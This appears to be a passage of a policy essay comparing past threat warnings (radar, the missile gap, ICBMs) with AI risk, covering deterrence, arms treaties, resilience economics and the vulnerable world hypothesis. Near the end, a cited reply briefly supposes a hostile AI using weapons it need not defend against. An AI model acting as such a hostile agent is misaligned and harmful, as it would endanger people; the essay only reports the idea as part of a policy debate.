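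That September General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, gave it a narrower first aim. By 2028 it is supposed to defend against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). He puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO, so outsiders cannot easily check his figure.

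The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* blames the thin defences on governments that kept changing their priorities and budgets. Steadier funding would have bought more interceptors, but it may not have solved the problem of decoy balloons, which cost the attacker very little.

### Safety without interception

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the usual explanation of why nuclear-armed countries have been fairly safe from invasion. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but it can deter an invasion because some of its missiles might survive an attack. Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would change this, because an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at once,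 using a plan that nobody could test beforehand.

Treaties helped by limiting defences, which seems backwards at first. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept American and Soviet (later Russian) missile defences small from 1972 to 2002. A shield that stops a fifth of a rival's missiles does not save the country it defends, but it gives the rival a reason to build a quarter more. The American Physical Society likewise points out that a shield affects the arms race immediately but protects decisively only once it is nearly perfect.

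This arrangement has weakened. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep informally to the treaty's central limits. In November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a report that the three governments were discussing a commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals.

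The ICBM is therefore a mixed precedent for AI. It shows that a weapon can remain impossible to intercept for decades without anyone using it. But retaliation deters only attackers whom the victim can identify and who have something to lose. A government planning to shut down a rival's power grid may fit that description, but a criminal gang or one person with a pathogen may not.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

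In 1934 Rowe warned that Britain would probably lose the next war unless scientists found a new way to help. They found one, partly because of his warning. When people act on a warning, the disaster may not happen, and the warning then looks foolish.

Anyone whose forecast fails can make this excuse, so it matters whether the response could have made the forecast wrong. America's reaction to the missile gap cannot explain why the Soviets had so few launchers in 1961, because Soviet leaders had apparently already decided to wait for a better missile.

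The forecast of deaths from bombing is harder to judge, because shelters and evacuation saved lives. But for the first sixty days it was about fifty times too high. Even if precautions had saved three out of every four people who would otherwise have died, it would still have been more than twelve times too high. Radar explains little of the remaining error, because it did little to stop the night raids.

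Another way to test a warning is to compare people who acted on it with similar people who did not. Some organisations received Mythos Preview early in 2026 and used it to repair their software. If attackers later do much more harm to comparable organisations that made no repairs than to these, the warning was sound and the repairs worked. If neither group suffers much even after attackers have equally capable tools, the danger was probably smaller than claimed. Researchers would have to choose the organisations carefully, because those with early access tended to be large and already well defended.

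The wording of a warning also matters. Rowe's "unless" gave officials something to do. Baldwin's speech may have added to the general alarm that made officials receptive to Rowe, but it gave them no reason to look for radar.

A warning can also help bring about what it predicts, as the alarm over the missile gap probably did to some extent. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, the CBO sees a similar risk in Golden Dome, because a shield that deters small attacks might encourage an enemy to launch a large one.

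### Which mistake costs more

There is a good argument for overestimating a threat, but it leaves out the harm that preparation can do. The argument is that a country may not recover from an attack it failed to prepare for, while preparing for one that never comes only wastes money.

Suppose an attack would cost a country 1,000 units, and p is the chance that the threat is real. The government can do nothing. It can spend 20 on resilience, such as backups and spare equipment, which halves the damage. Or it can spend 60 on a crash arms programme that cuts the damage by 60% but alarms a rival, adding three percentage points to the chance of a separate war that would also cost 1,000. The expected costs are

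- nothing: 1,000p
- resilience: 20 + 500p
- crash programme: 60 + 30 + 400p

| Chance that the threat is real | Do nothing | Resilience | Crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 30 | 98 |
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 130 |
| 30% | 300 | 170 | 210 |
| 80% | 800 | 420 | 410 |

Resilience is worth funding once the chance that the warning is true exceeds 4%, so a government should often act on a warning it thinks is probably false. The crash programme is better than doing nothing only above 15%, and better than resilience only above 70%. These numbers are invented, and a smaller risk of provoking the rival would strengthen the case for the crash programme.

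The example also shows why prudence does not excuse exaggeration. An official who thinks the chance is 10% might announce 80% to make sure that people act. The crash programme looks slightly better than the other options at 80%, but at 10% it is the worst of them, worse even than doing nothing.

Planners tend to overlook the danger of provoking a rival. The American Physical Society notes that new weapons take a decade or more to develop, so planners must guess what an enemy will have in twenty years. They assume the worst because overpreparing seems safer, and when both sides do this, the arms race speeds up. With AI, the overreaction could itself be catastrophic. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a weapon that could disarm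 it might attack first.

Expected-cost reasoning also fails if the possible loss has no limit, because even a tiny probability then justifies any expense. Fearon calls such arguments "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If debaters may assume that AI can do anything physics allows, he writes, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

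### What is different about software

In 1940 the defenders wore down the Luftwaffe's aircraft and crews, but an AI hacker has no crew to lose. If defenders block it, the attacker can start an identical copy with some computing time. The loss rate therefore matters far less for AI attacks than it did for bombing.

Defenders can copy their repairs as well. Shooting down a V-1 over Kent did nothing to stop the next one, but a programmer who fixes a software flaw can send the repair to every machine that has the flaw. A failed attack may also reveal its method to defenders everywhere, who can then look for it, so the attacker risks losing the use of that technique. The slow pace of repairs in 2026 shows that defenders do not yet get the full benefit.

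Defenders may also be able to use the attacker's own weapon. The RAF could not use the Luftwaffe's bombers to find gaps in its radar, but a company can run the same model a hacker would use and repair the flaws it finds before the hacker exploits them. The hacker can also test an attack against a copy of the company's defences. The history of bombers and missiles is a poor guide to which side gains more from this testing.

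Evidence is also harder to gather. In 1961 the American government could count launch sites because they were slow to build and stayed in place. A trained model is a file, and someone can copy it far faster than a launch site could be built. Companies control most of the leading models and the records of what those models can do, and have commercial reasons to publish some results and withhold others. Government testers such as AISI help, but they can test only the models they have access to.

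Large computers are easier to count than files. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suggests in Kreps and colleagues that inspectors could keep accounts of computing power. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, and few companies make the best ones, so a country could show that most of its capacity was "spoken for". Satellites can photograph a data centre much as they photographed Plesetsk, but Brundage doubts that outside signs alone would reveal whether the computers inside were doing civilian or military work.

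### From unstoppable attack to central control

In the 1930s some people concluded that only an international air police could control bombers. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best modern case for that kind of step.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most are useful or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a few household materials. Governments could not have deterred everyone, and there would have been no factories to inspect. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes his hypothesis that continued progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", meaning a world with little ability to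 police people before they act, weak global governance, and people with many different motives. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that disputes his remedy, devastation means the death of at least 15% of humanity or a halving of world output for more than a decade.

The argument is strong if a dangerous capability becomes easy to acquire. Suppose a million people could each cause such a disaster, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries that year is 63%. If police prevent 99% of attempts, the chance of disaster falls to about 1% a year, but over a century it is still 63%. If they prevent 99.9%, the chance over a century is about 10%. Fearon, who is calm about nuclear war between AI-equipped states, agrees that if everyone could make a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion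 people would try.

Bostrom's conclusion is more careful than some critics suggest. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that he considers mass surveillance necessary only if such a black ball exists. Otherwise he treats the case for surveillance and global governance as roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he discusses the drawbacks of both. Hanson's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) doubts that technology is moving towards anything like easy nuclear weapons and warns against relying too much on governance.

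Whether an unstoppable attack justifies centralised control also depends on which kind of defence has failed. Bostrom's argument holds only if people can neither block an attack nor limit its harm once it starts. If they can limit the harm, policing does not have to be nearly perfect. Cutting the deaths from each successful attack to a tenth saves as many lives as raising the share of attempts that police prevent from 90% to 99%, and it might also bring the toll below Bostrom's threshold. Stocks of masks, faster vaccines, offline backups and spare electrical transformers all limit harm, and none requires surveillance of the whole population.

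A central authority is also a single target that can be captured or disabled. Britain's air defence was less vulnerable because Dowding let sector controllers direct their own fighters, and the RAF could replace a bombed radar station with a mobile one. An agency with a monopoly on powerful AI and surveillance of everyone else would be far more dangerous than any one of many smaller bodies if the wrong people controlled it. Dispersal also adds risk, because each additional holder of a dangerous model could turn out to be a thief, a fool or an attacker, so it suits repair tools and medical supplies better than recipes for pathogens.

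Central control is most practical for the largest models, because they need scarce chips. Brundage thinks rules for these models could work, but calls it infeasible to ensure compliance across the many smaller systems. He wants societies to invest in resilience because some developers will stay outside any agreement. Bostrom's remedy is therefore weakest against the cheap, widespread capabilities that worry him most. Controls on the largest models may still delay the spread of a capability long enough for people to prepare for it.

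### Does the balance ever change?

All of this assumes that AI could greatly shift the offence-defence balance, which the writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts. He argues that the cost of computing has fallen ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but shows almost no long-run trend. He suggests that attackers also have to defend themselves, so a technology that helps attack may not favour anyone for long. In his view, the burden of proof is on people who expect AI to be different.

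*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* gives the main reply, which is that deaths do not measure the balance, because the balance is specific to two opponents and what they are fighting over. Strong defences can even make a war longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. A brief advantage may also be enough for an attacker, since many conquerors later lost their edge, but too late to help the people they had conquered. And a hostile AI might not need to defend itself against its own weapons, since it would not have to breathe air it had poisoned.

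According to the reply, wars killing more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide were also unknown before 1600 and came several times a century afterwards. One reader attributed this change to more of the world fighting at the same time, as it did in the twentieth century. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but barely affected the world total. This explanation weakens the point as evidence about weapons.

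Tabarrok's record has a selection problem of its own. People put their money and data online only because they could protect them reasonably well, so what is online today is what could be defended. And if a new weapon had ended a civilisation, no one would be left to look back over its history.

The history of air attack supports each side, depending on whether we measure the balance between attack and defence or the number of deaths. By 1940 Britain's defenders had an advantage over day bombers that they had lacked in the early 1930s, but this shift doesn't appear in a graph of war deaths over six centuries. The ICBM has given attackers an advantage over interceptors since 1957, yet nobody has died in a nuclear missile attack. Tabarrok is right that people adapt, often by means other than a better interceptor. But adaptation took Britain years, and Britain was lucky that Germany had neither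 the bombers nor the nearby bases to exploit the gap before the radar chain was ready.
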